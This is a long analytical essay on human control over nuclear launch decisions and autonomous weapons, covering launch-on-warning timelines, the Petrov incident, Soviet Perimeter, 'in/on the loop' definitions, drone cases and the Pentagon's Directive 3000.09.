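One reason is "common-mode error", in which a single cause defeats several safeguards. Every extra guard is another person who might help the attackers, and a single traitor can undo the work of the rest. Another reason is shirking, since people check less carefully when they expect someone else to check as well. Norman suspects that this happened with NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed after reviews involving more than 100 people, apparently because switches had been installed upside down. The third is overconfidence, since people who feel protected take more risks. In *More Will Be Worse*, Sagan applied this point to countries, arguing that help with weapons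 safety could be "highly counterproductive" if it gave new nuclear states false confidence.

Some of these arguments apply to launch crews better than others. An extra guard who is dishonest adds a danger because guards have access to the site, but a traitor on a launch crew still cannot launch without the other required votes. Shirking is the more serious worry for launch crews, because an officer who trusts a partner may confirm a message without really reading it.

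Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepted that guards influence each other but showed how much Sagan's results depended on his assumptions. In Sagan's shirking example, a lone guard is 75 percent effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If one effective guard is enough to stop an attack, two succeed 84 percent of the time, three do no better, and six are useless. Bunn instead assumed that each new guard reduces the others' effectiveness by 15 percent of its current level. The success rate then peaks at about 92 percent with five guards and declines slowly as more are added. With a 5 percent reduction, the success rate rises to nearly 100 percent and stays there.

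No public data showed which curve was right, and Bunn suggested collecting some from mock attacks. He also pointed out that a very small force may have too few people for a two-person rule. Ghaffarzadegan (2008) later simulated a growing guard force in *How a System Backfires* and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms, shared causes and shirking. This result makes the two mechanisms plausible, but a simulation built on Sagan's hypotheses cannot measure how strong they are at a real base.

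Defenders of the system can point out that nobody is known to have launched or detonated a US nuclear weapon without authority. Sagan gives the military some credit for this, concluding in a passage reproduced in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* that the organisations in charge during the Cold War were less successful than people knew, but more successful than anyone should reasonably have expected.

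Sixty years without an unauthorised launch does rule out a very high annual risk. Assuming, as a simplification, that the risk was the same every year and each year was independent, a 20 percent annual risk would have had about a two-in-a-million chance of producing that record. A 5 percent annual risk, which would still be appalling for nuclear weapons, is much harder to exclude, because it would produce the same record about one time in 20.

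The record also cannot show which safeguard prevented unauthorised launches, because that depends on how often anyone tried to launch without orders. If hardly anyone did, the main safeguard may have been the screening or the officers' ordinary decency, while the locks and second keys went largely untested. The record also covers only one kind of failure. The Department of Defense defines an unauthorised detonation as one that the president did not authorise, so a strike that the president ordered because of a false alarm would not count.

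## How much did humans in nuclear command really decide?

A president who ordered a nuclear strike because of a false alarm would break no rule. The codes would match, and the crews would turn their keys and launch the missiles. Only the people who assess the warning, and then the president, could prevent such a strike, so it matters how much time they would have and how free they would be to say no.

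The time to decide is shortest in a launch on warning. *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair, 2018) puts the flight time at 30 minutes for missiles from the other side of the world and 15 minutes for missiles from submarines closer to the United States. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) follows a warning through the US system step by step. Together, their estimates give roughly this timeline for a large attack with land-based Russian missiles.

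| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | Infrared satellites detect the rocket plumes, and ground stations pass the data to the command centres |
| The next few | Warning crews tell their commanders how confident they are that the attack is real, and a conference begins |
| About 10 | Ground radars can pick up the missiles in flight |
| Between the first report and about 25 | The president joins, hears a briefing that may last only 30 seconds, and decides |
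| About 25 | Last moment to order a launch before the warheads arrive |
| About 30 | The warheads arrive |

The 25-minute mark leaves five minutes for launch, because Blair thinks as many as 400 US missiles could leave their silos within five minutes of the order. A president who joined at minute 10 would then have 15 minutes. Published estimates are all lower. The Nuclear Threat Initiative allows at most 12 minutes, the Congressional Research Service cites analysts who expect less than 10, and Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, allows two or three at best. Blair gave a maximum of 10 minutes in The Japan Times (2017), then six or less for some high-threat situations in his 2018 article. The estimates probably allow different amounts of time for confirming the attack and reaching the president. No president has ever had to make this decision, so none of the estimates can be checked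 against a real case.

Checking a warning uses up the minutes the president has to decide. At Congress's request, the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, studied this problem in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019). The study explains that officers may treat an attack on the United States as real only if two sources using different physical principles, such as satellites and radar, both report it. This is a good rule, and it would have exposed the false alarm of June 1980 within minutes. But Knight-Boyle warns that a president under pressure might order a launch before the radars report.

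### Choosing from prepared options

A new president either keeps the previous president's guidance on nuclear use or issues new guidance. Planners turn the guidance into targets and strike options, lawyers review them, and the results go into a "black book" that a military aide carries near the president. Jimmy Carter complained that the book was too dense to use quickly, so the military simplified it. A former aide to Bill Clinton compared the simplified version to a breakfast menu at Denny's, an American restaurant chain.

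The president may also reject every option or ask for a new one. According to Knight-Boyle, planners can put together a small strike fairly quickly, but not one with hundreds of weapons and new objectives. Chambers and colleagues expect presidents to rely most on prepared options when time is shortest. The number of prepared options may be growing. In *Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button*, Klippenstein (2026) quotes Elbridge Colby, a Pentagon official, on increasing the nuclear options available to the president. More options could allow a smaller response, but a president would have to understand them in the same few minutes.

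Blair thinks the procedure also pushes the president towards launching. He calls this "jamming", and cites General Lee Butler, a former commander of the strategic forces, who described a system "structured to drive the president invariably toward a decision to launch under attack". On this account, officers follow checklists and everyone expects the president to approve retaliation. Blair reports that in exercises and real incidents the alert often failed to reach advisers in time, sometimes leaving the president alone with the head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces.

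Chambers and colleagues disagree. They say that a launch is possible but not the presumed outcome, and that a president can always wait. They also report that the military has made the conference scripts more conversational and less like an interrogation, and has trained less intently for a massive attack. Their main argument is that an enemy cannot find the submarines, which could retaliate even if every land-based missile were lost. Successive administrations have therefore made it policy not to rely on launch on warning.

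Both accounts can be true. Policy permits the president to wait, but a procedure built for speed may make waiting feel like a mistake. Chambers and colleagues concede part of Blair's case, since they found that most of the senior people likely to advise the president had minimal exposure to the process. Outsiders cannot tell whether a president would wait, partly because, as Hays (2026) describes in *On the Precipice*, the government is deliberately ambiguous about whether the United States would launch on warning, after the first explosions or only once the attack was over.

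Politicians have disliked the arrangement but haven't changed it. As a candidate in 2000, George W. Bush called the capability for a quick launch an "unnecessary vestige" of the Cold War, according to the National Security Archive. The missiles are still on alert. Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner for the Joint Chiefs whom Knight-Boyle interviewed, gives two reasons for keeping them on alert. Minuteman guidance systems often fail to restart after they are turned off. And if both sides took their missiles off alert, a crisis could start a race to put them back on, and the side that finished first might be tempted to strike first.

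### Why two people turn the keys but one gives the order

The two-person rule is consistent with the president's sole authority because both guard against the president's subordinates. The rule stops a subordinate from starting a war without the president, and sole authority stops subordinates from blocking a president who wants to fight one.

Refusal by a few officers would achieve little. Five crews of two control each squadron of 50 land-based missiles. Knight-Boyle points out that a launch needs only two crews' votes, so six of the ten officers could refuse and the missiles would still launch. The crews also cannot verify that the president gave the order. The president's card, the "biscuit", only proves the president's identity to the command centre. The Pentagon's war room and its alternates hold the codes that unlock the missiles. Blair writes that when these codes match, the crews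 assume the order came from the president.

In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to launch Minuteman missiles, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him. According to the journalist Ron Rosenbaum, the Air Force held that a launch officer did not need to know whether the order was lawful, and Hering replied that he did, because he was a human being.

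The Air Force had a point, because a deterrent is weak if it depends on each crew's opinion of the president. But its answer would have been more convincing if someone higher up had been responsible for asking, as Hering did, whether the president ordering a launch was sane.

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee returned to this at a November 2017 hearing. Senator Chris Murphy feared that Donald Trump was so unstable he might order a strike "wildly out of step" with national interests (Lincoln Daily News, *Senate committee questions Trump's nuclear authority*, 2017). Robert Kehler, a retired general who had led Strategic Command, replied that the military must refuse illegal orders, and that nuclear weapons are also subject to the requirements of necessity, proportionality and distinction between soldiers and civilians (PBS, *Ex-general says nuclear launch order can be refused*, 2017).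 All three witnesses thought that safeguards existed and urged Congress to be careful about changing them (Arms Control Association, *Senate Examines Launch Authority*).

The value of Kehler's safeguard depends on who starts the conversation. If a president called the Pentagon unprompted to order a strike, there would be no deadline. Kehler told Knight-Boyle that officers would ask what was going on and bring in advisers. He would expect them to say they needed more information rather than "no". That would probably stop a president who had lost control one morning.

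The legal check on a president's order offers much less protection in a war or crisis, when a strike is easier to justify. Weaver told Knight-Boyle that he was not very worried about a president going crazy, but that there is not much protection against one who is "erratic in a war". Military lawyers have already approved the prepared options for certain circumstances, so an officer would find it harder to call one illegal. Blair adds that the Pentagon would normally send the order straight to the crews, so the head of Strategic Command could probably not cancel it in time. The Congressional Research Service thinks that legal doubts would more likely lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal.

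Senior officials have twice tried to add a check of their own. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, alarmed by Richard Nixon's behaviour, told officers to consult him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger before carrying out a nuclear order. In the last days of Trump's first term, General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, asked officers to call him if such an order came. Milley later told Congress that he was in the "chain of communication" but not in the chain of command. Neither man could veto an order, and officers had no duty to wait for either man's approval.

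### The case for a second vote

Several proposals would make such a check official. A bill by Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would require Congress to approve any nuclear first strike. The scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed that, unless the country is under attack, the defense secretary must certify that an order came from the president, and the attorney general must certify that it is legal. Blair considered this one of the strongest proposals, partly because it would also guard against forged orders from hackers. Another bill now before Congress would only require the defense secretary to notify Congress before carrying out an order in an undeclared war.

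Knight-Boyle sees problems with requiring anyone else's approval or certification. A veto for an unelected official may be unconstitutional. The second person might be dead or out of reach, or might disagree with the president while missiles were on their way. A defense secretary whom the president appointed may not be much of a check. Lawyers could also argue at length about whether a threatened attack was imminent enough to count as one.

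The objections about speed apply mainly to retaliation, which Betts and Waxman exempt. For a first strike with no attack under way, an hour's delay would usually do little harm, and somebody could designate substitutes in advance. Schlesinger was an appointee himself, which weakens the objection about appointees. The objections about the Constitution and the blurred line between a first strike and a response to an imminent attack are serious. A second vote for first use still seems worth having, though it would do nothing about a false alarm. The question remains open in practice. During the Iran war, Slovic and McDermott's *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* (2026) called on both groups to restrain the president.

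### Petrov and Perimeter

The best-known case of a person overruling a warning computer occurred shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, when Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre for the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. His screens reported one missile launch from the United States, then four more, and the computer rated the warning as highly reliable. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that he distrusted the new system and that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, but he also put his chances of being right at about fifty-fifty. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket plumes. Petrov's judgement gave commanders a reason to disbelieve the computer before ground radars could confirm or rule out an attack. It is much less certain that he prevented a war. David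 Hoffman reported in *The Washington Post* in 1999 that the alert had already gone to the General Staff automatically, so Petrov was not the only person who could have stopped it. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, doubts that Soviet leaders would have launched on the satellite warning alone. Much of the story also comes from what Petrov and his former commander said years later.

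The Soviet Union also prepared for an attack that left nobody in Moscow to order retaliation. Its Perimeter system, which went on duty in 1985, relied on rockets that carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. They would fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles, bypassing the missiles' crews.

Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009) draws on Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on the system, and describes three conditions for its use. The leadership had to activate it in a crisis, contact with the leadership had to fail, and sensors had to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Then a few officers in a deep bunker would decide whether to fire the command rockets. Machines handled detection and nearly all of the execution, and the crew authorised the launch. It is unclear how free the crew were to refuse. If they had been instructed to fire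 once the conditions were met, they had almost no real control.

Soviet designers seem to have considered a system without a crew. Viktor Surikov, a missile designer, told the American researcher John Hines in the 1990s that they had designed a fully automatic version but the military leadership had rejected it. Yarynich also insisted that people remained in the system. But Varfolomei Korobushin, a former senior officer of the rocket forces, described to Hines a system that would launch automatically once its sensors were triggered. Most of the evidence suggests that the system had a human crew, but that evidence comes from the recollections of elderly men rather than from documents.

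### What the human decision achieved

Nuclear practice did best at keeping authority with the legitimate decider, at least against rogue subordinates. Even that authority was partly a formality during the Cold War. According to Blair's article, Eisenhower's practice of predelegation continued through Reagan's presidency, and the government rolled it back only when the Cold War ended. Perimeter would have passed the decision to a few officers whom no one had chosen to lead the country.

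Officers also caught errors, but the system had no reliable way to catch a mistake by the president. Chambers and colleagues report that officers identified every past false missile warning before it reached a presidential decision, including one in 1979 that came from a test scenario loaded into the warning system. They see a greater risk in the middle of a war, when confusion and haste could lead to a strike that fails to achieve its aim or provokes an unforeseen reaction.

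Formal responsibility was clear, because everyone would know that the president had given the order. But a president with six minutes to choose from a menu of strike options would be responsible for targets that planners had picked, perhaps under a predecessor's guidance, and for acting on a warning that nobody in the room could check.

Requiring a human decision did little to slow a launch. Engineers and officers spent decades speeding up every other step of a launch on warning so that the president could have a few minutes to decide. Leaders gained time from weapons that could survive an attack. A president who trusts the submarines to survive can let the 25-minute mark pass without launching. Yarynich defended Perimeter on similar grounds, arguing that a Soviet leader who doubted a warning could activate the system and wait, knowing retaliation would still be possible.

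## What separates in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop?

The Soviet Perimeter system had humans in the loop if, as Yarynich said, its crew had to fire the command rockets. A fully automatic version would have left them out of the loop. Between these two, a person is on the loop when a machine fires by itself but the person watches and can stop it.

The labels are clear enough for a system with one big decision, but they are harder to apply to a drone that finds its own targets, needs permission to attack some of them and sometimes loses contact with its operator.

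### From undersea robots to weapons

The idea of grading machines by how much they leave to people comes from underwater engineering. In the 1970s divers were reaching the limit of how deep they could safely work, and nobody could yet build a robot to replace them. Engineers looked at remote-controlled vehicles whose computers could do small parts of a job alone, such as unscrewing a nut. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how an operator and a computer could share control of such vehicles and proposed ten levels of automation. This was the first scale of its kind, according to *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019).

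The table below uses the wording that became standard after Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens revised the scale in 2000. It roughly matches the levels to the loop terms and to the Pentagon's three classes of weapons.

| Level | What the computer does | Where the human is | Nearest Pentagon class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the person decides and acts | In the loop | None |
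| 2 to 4 | Offers every option, a few, or only one | In the loop | Semi-autonomous |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | In the loop | Semi-autonomous |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | On the loop | Operator-supervised autonomous |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Out of the loop for that action | Autonomous |
| 8 and 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked, or only if it decides to | Out of the loop | Autonomous |
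| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | Out of the loop | Autonomous |

The biggest change is between level 5, where the computer acts only if the operator approves, and level 6, where it acts unless the operator objects. The Pentagon draws its main line in the same place, since it treats operator-supervised weapons as a kind of autonomous weapon. Level 7 is hard to classify because someone who learns of a shot only afterwards is out of the loop for that shot but may still be able to stop the next one.

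Semi-autonomous weapons don't always fit the strict meaning of "in the loop". Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* quotes the Pentagon's definition, which limits such a weapon to engaging "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. An operator can therefore select a group of tanks and let the weapon choose among them.

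Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also split a task into four stages, each with its own level of automation: acquiring information (sensing), analysing it (assessing), choosing an action, and carrying it out (executing). Authorising is not a separate stage in their scheme, because the level of automation determines whether the computer needs permission. A ship's gun could search for missiles and track them on its own, then wait for an officer to approve each burst. Most people would describe that officer as in the loop, although the machine did all the sensing and most of the assessing.

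The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman rejects the single scale that runs from human control to automation, calling it "mind-limiting" in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Such a scale implies that more of one means less of the other. Shneiderman treats them as two separate dimensions and wants designers to aim for high levels of both.

The phrase "on the loop" entered military planning through drones. The US Air Force's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009) used it for people who monitor a machine's decisions as it carries them out. The plan described future drones that could decide for themselves whether to attack, while people kept "the authority and ability to override the system", as Engadget's *US Air Force says decision-making attack drones will be here by 2047* (2009) put it. This is close to level 6, but a supervisor with a veto is a simple idea,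 and the Air Force could have arrived at it without Sheridan and Verplank. The phrase remained in use after the Air Force replaced the plan with *RPA Vector* in February 2014.

*Losing Humanity*, a November 2012 report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, made the three-way split common. The report called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, which critics had often lumped together with ordinary, remotely piloted drones until then. Duck of Minerva, a blog about international politics, credited the report with drawing clear lines between the three categories.

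The Pentagon issued its first directive on autonomous weapons two days later, according to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013). Two days is too short for a published report to have shaped the directive, so both probably drew on a debate already under way.

*Losing Humanity* counted a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision was so limited that the person had no real influence.

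### When a veto comes too late

The power to stop a weapon is useful only if the person has enough time to notice a problem, understand it and act before the weapon fires.

If a warship's radar detects a missile 6 kilometres away, flying towards the ship at 300 metres per second, the missile will hit in 20 seconds (6,000 ÷ 300). An officer who wants to stop the ship's automatic gun from shooting it down has less time, because the gun must fire before the missile arrives. If the gun opens fire when the missile is 1.5 kilometres away, the officer has 15 seconds (4,500 ÷ 300).

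Suppose, for illustration, that the officer needs 3 seconds to notice the alert, 8 to work out whether the object really is a missile and 2 to press the stop button. That makes 13 seconds, so the veto works with 2 seconds to spare. Small changes are enough to make it useless:

- If the object flies twice as fast, the officer has 7.5 seconds, and the gun fires while they are still working out what it is.
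- If the radar first detects the object at 4 kilometres, the officer has about 8 seconds.
- If two objects appear together and the officer needs 8 seconds to assess each one, the total rises to 21 seconds.
- If the officer is far away and the signal takes a second in each direction, the margin disappears.

Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* makes the same complaint about real systems. It argues that events will often move too fast for a suitable human intervention, and that network delays add to the risk when the supervisor is remote. Engineers knew about the problem before the Air Force wrote its 2009 plan. *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (Miller, 2005), a paper for the Air Force's research laboratory, distinguished a machine that needs approval from one that a supervisor can override. It warned that an override may come too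 late or make the system unstable.

Requiring approval would change only what happens if the officer is too slow, not how much time they have. If they don't act in time, a gun that needs approval does not fire and the missile may hit the ship, while a gun that allows a veto fires and may kill the crew of a friendly aircraft. The better arrangement depends on which mistake is worse. For nuclear weapons, a mistaken launch is plainly worse, which is a good reason to require approval there even if a navy does not require it for a ship's gun. The Conversation's *We need to keep humans in the loop when robots fight wars* argues that people should be in the firing loop where the pace of battle permits, but treats Phalanx, a gun that defends ships at close range, as a case where they can only be on the loop once the system is active.

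The officer's most useful decision may therefore be the earlier one of whether to switch the gun to automatic, when there may be time to check for friendly aircraft nearby. Once the gun is running, the hardest part is likely to be understanding what is on the screen, as it was for the US Patriot missile crews involved in shooting down allied aircraft in 2003.

### Harpy, Altius and Kargu-2

Weapons that choose their own targets existed before the debate about them. From the early 1990s, Israel's Harpy drone could detect, attack and destroy enemy radars. According to Just Security, it arguably meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, which is one that can pick and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on.

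A person decides to launch a Harpy drone, which then finds a radar to hit. If the operator had only a general area in mind, the human is out of the loop for the choice of target. If the operator sent it after the radars of one known air-defence battery, the Pentagon might count those radars as a "specific target group" and call the same drone semi-autonomous.

The Pentagon has not clearly explained how specific a target group must be, though its examples include a particular formation of enemy tanks. Just Security describes a hypothetical case in which a commander sends a swarm of drones after a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover, so the group the commander selected no longer exists. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for each tank, or how they would tell those tanks from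 others in the area.

The Altius 600 and 700, made by the American company Anduril, are harder to classify because their hardware allows different degrees of human control. They can recognise and track targets, and several can coordinate an attack under one operator. Anduril has marketed the Altius as having an operator on the loop, which would let it attack unless somebody intervened. But its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that once the drone has found a possible target, the operator must still decide whether to attack. On that account, the drone could run at level 6, but its users run it at level 5. This evidence comes from the company itself, so it does not establish what every user does in combat.

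In the case of the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, people dispute both what happened and what to call it. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council said that government forces may have used the drone in Libya's civil war. The drones reportedly found supply convoys and retreating fighters and attacked them without a data connection to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the Kargu-2 had acted as a fully autonomous weapon. Its manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says that a human operator is meant to carry out its precision strikes.

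The missing data connection does not settle whether the Kargu-2 used in Libya was autonomous. Just Security describes early versions of another drone, the Switchblade 600, that could keep chasing a target after losing contact, but only if an operator had already selected that target. The Kargu-2 was semi-autonomous if operators chose its targets before the connection ended, and autonomous if the drone chose them afterwards. The public evidence does not show which happened.

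Even analysts who agree on the facts can disagree on the label. Just Security reports that in February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a drone that can reportedly find, select and attack targets with no operator involved. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy and that the V2U comes closest. Yet the same article later describes Russia as "already fielding fully autonomous systems". The labels differ partly because CSIS uses a stricter definition than the Pentagon. It expects a truly autonomous drone to plan its own route and navigate without GPS as well as choose its target. The Harpy could meet the Pentagon's test more than 30 years ago without having all of these abilities.

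### Which decision counts?

Many critics think the labels are too vague to be useful, and often cite the AMRAAM, a missile that US fighter pilots fire at other aircraft. The pilot finds an aircraft on radar, determines that it is hostile and fires the missile. The missile flies to a chosen area, switches on its own radar, finds the aircraft and calculates how to intercept it. Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024) argues that whether a human is in the loop depends entirely on how one defines the loop. The pilot is in the loop if it includes the decision to fire, but out of the loop if it covers only the missile's final approach. King's Centre for Military Ethics' *Principles into Practice* uses the same example to urge people to specify which loop they mean.

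The loop can also be defined much more broadly. The Conversation separates a "policy loop" from a "firing loop" and places people only in the policy loop for naval mines, because someone decides to lay the mine but nobody decides to set it off when a ship passes. Under a wide enough definition, every weapon has a human in the loop because someone always chose to use it, so the label would not exclude any weapon.

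Miller's paper compares a commander's approval to a boss's approval of travel plans. An assistant told "Get me to LAX on Monday" has far more freedom than one told which website to use and what kind of flight to book, even if the boss must approve the plan in both cases. Similarly, a commander can approve a single shot or a whole mission.

Critics also point out that the label depends on rules of use as well as hardware. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) argues for replacing the loop framework with meaningful human control. It cites the legal scholar Brian Cox's description of a system that can run with a human in, on or out of the loop, "depending on the preference of the operator". The Altius appears to be a weapon of this kind. A label for such a weapon describes its current use and may be wrong after orders change.

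These are good reasons to name the decision before applying a label, but the labels are still meaningful. Once the decision is named, the label specifies who must act for the weapon to use force. If an officer faints, the weapon won't fire if the officer was in the loop, but it will if the officer was on the loop. If the human is out of the loop, the officer's health makes no difference. An AMRAAM pilot is in the loop for the decision to attack a particular aircraft, however the missile steers itself. Inspectors could check an Altius similarly by testing what it does when nobody answers its request, although they would have to repeat the test after each change to the software or the rules.

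Command software is a harder case. CSIS argues that the choice of target is moving from the drone to the software that combines sensor data and assigns targets to weapons. It wants the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon to cover such software when it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. That definition would still leave out software that needs a commander's approval, even if the review is brief. Suppose the software lists 200 targets, a commander approves them all with one click, and drones carry out the attacks. The commander is in the loop because nothing happens without the click, but a ten-minute review would allow an average of only three seconds per target.

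## What does the US directive on autonomous weapons require?

The commander who approves 200 targets with one click may be doing more than US policy requires. The Department of Defense first issued its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012. The latest known published version is the 2023 revision.

The main requirement in both versions is that designers build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Neither version defines "appropriate".

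In *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office wrote the 2023 version, takes the phrase to mean that a person makes an informed decision before the use of force, so that somebody is accountable and the attack is lawful. A commander can make that decision when sending a weapon on a mission, and nobody then has to approve each shot.

Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 version, told C4ISRNET (2019) that the directive lacked an overarching policy on autonomy and human control, for example on whether a soldier should make the final decision or only oversee the process. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised version an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks.

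One argument for the vague wording is that the same sentence has to cover a ship's gun firing at missiles and a drone searching for tanks, and one fixed rule would suit at least one of them badly. But the vagueness also means that an outsider can hardly ever show that the Pentagon has broken the directive.

### Which weapons count as autonomous

Under the directive, whether a weapon is autonomous depends only on who selects the target. Dan Saxon's *A human touch* (2016), a chapter on the directive's origins, explains that the drafters chose this test to focus on lethality. A drone that takes off, navigates and lands by itself is still semi-autonomous if an operator selects its targets.

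An operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may also pick a "specific target group". The 2012 version did not define this term. The 2023 version requires a discrete group, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, and excludes a general class of targets or a particular model of tank. A drone sent after four bombers that an operator has found on radar is therefore semi-autonomous, while one sent to attack any enemy bomber it meets is autonomous.

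Saxon thinks the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is becoming "a distinction without a difference". His example is a US anti-ship missile that the United States calls semi-autonomous, although it can fly hundreds of miles after release, then identify and destroy a ship without human oversight. The 2023 definition helps a little with such cases, but it still depends heavily on the operator's intentions, which nobody can check by inspecting the missile.

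The directive excludes some systems, including cyber weapons, mines, unguided munitions and unarmed vehicles. It also excludes systems that are not weapons, which probably include stand-alone software that recommends targets to a commander. That gap has become more important since 2023. NOTUS's June 2026 article *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes how AI models such as Claude and ChatGPT can help troops identify likely targets, as in the war with Iran. The directive binds only the Defense Department. Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic points out that this leaves out the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad.

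### What changed in 2023

Horowitz told reporters that the revision was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense. That is fair for the main requirement, but several of the smaller changes matter.

| Subject | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of testing and training | To "ensure" that the weapon works as expected | To give "sufficient confidence" that it does |
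| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, area and other conditions |
| Military officer who must approve | Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Vice chairman |
| Defensive weapons exempt from senior review | Supervised weapons that protect crewed bases, ships and vehicles | Also those that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels, or that stand away from the base they protect |
| Semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle loses contact | It must not choose new targets | No separate rule |
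| Changes to an approved weapon | New tests | New tests, and a new senior review if the change is substantial |
| Urgent waiver | Cannot cover the legal review | No such exception, though a separate duty to hold a legal review remains |

In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, a line-by-line commentary on the revision, Scharre (2023) calls "sufficient confidence" a softer requirement than "ensure". It is also more realistic, because no amount of testing can guarantee how a weapon will behave against an enemy who is trying to fool it. Scharre thinks the new limit on area prevents the Pentagon from fielding autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography.

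The wider exemption for defensive weapons, by contrast, loosens the rules. Scharre explains that the old rules kept people near a supervised weapon, where they could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. Under the new rules, the Navy could put an air-defence system like Aegis on an uncrewed ship without special approval. Someone would still supervise it, but over a data link that might fail.

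The rule about lost contact addressed the situation in dispute over the Kargu-2 drone in Libya. Removing it probably changes less than it seems to, because a drone designed to pick its own targets after losing contact has an autonomous mode, and the 2023 version requires a senior review for any weapon with such a mode unless another exemption applies.

The services must test the hardware and software of both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons under realistic conditions, look for unexpected behaviour, and test again after changes. If a weapon uses AI, they must also confirm that they can quickly reprogram it with new data. A weapon that cannot complete an attack within the limits its commander intended must break off or ask an operator for more input.

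These requirements allow for some mistakes. In the 2023 version, minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission, but the directive gives no figure for what is acceptable.

### How a drone would pass through the review

Horowitz uses a possible future weapon to illustrate how the senior review works. The US Air Force is developing "collaborative combat aircraft", drones that fly alongside a crewed fighter whose pilot oversees their use of force. A second generation might search for enemy bombers and attack them without the pilot's approval.

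The Air Force could research this drone, build prototypes and experiment with them without any senior review. Before starting formal development, it would have to work through a flow chart in the directive, which asks four things:

- Is the weapon only semi-autonomous, or close enough to one that has already passed a review? It is neither, because it chooses among enemy bombers and nobody has reviewed anything like it.
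- Is it a supervised weapon that defends a crewed base or vehicle against a sudden or massed attack, and targets only equipment? No, it goes out looking for bombers.
- Is it a supervised weapon that defends an uncrewed vehicle and targets only equipment? No.
- Does it use only non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment? No, it fires missiles.

A yes to any of these questions would have exempted the drone from senior review. Because all the answers are no, the Air Force must send a request to the under secretary of defense for policy. The drone needs that official's approval, as well as that of the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. A working group of lawyers, testers and other officials advises them.

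These three would check seven points, mostly about the design and the plans for testing. They would ask whether the drone stays within the time and area its commander sets, and what it does if it runs out of time. They would also have to consider the risk to anything that is not a target, which for this drone would surely include airliners. Lawyers would complete a preliminary review of whether the weapon is lawful.

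The drone would need a second approval before any unit could use it in operations. The under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research as a reviewer, and the seven points require results, whereas plans were enough for the first review. The Air Force would have to show, for example, that trained crews understand what the drone can and cannot do, that tests covered ways an enemy might try to confuse it, and that engineers can correct bad behaviour quickly. The lawyers would also finish their review.

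Approval covers only the kind of use the officials considered. If the Air Force later wanted the drone to attack trucks, the change would probably be substantial enough to require both reviews again, because trucks are harder to tell apart from civilian vehicles than bombers are from airliners.

On an actual mission, a commander would order the drones into an area to attack bombers. The drones would find the bombers and fire without a person approving individual shots. In Horowitz's view, the commander has exercised human judgement by authorising the mission and is accountable for the result.

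The deputy defense secretary may waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". The waiver covers only the senior approvals and the points that the officials check, so the basic requirement to allow for human judgement would remain. But the three officials responsible for checking that the weapon meets this requirement would no longer have to do so.

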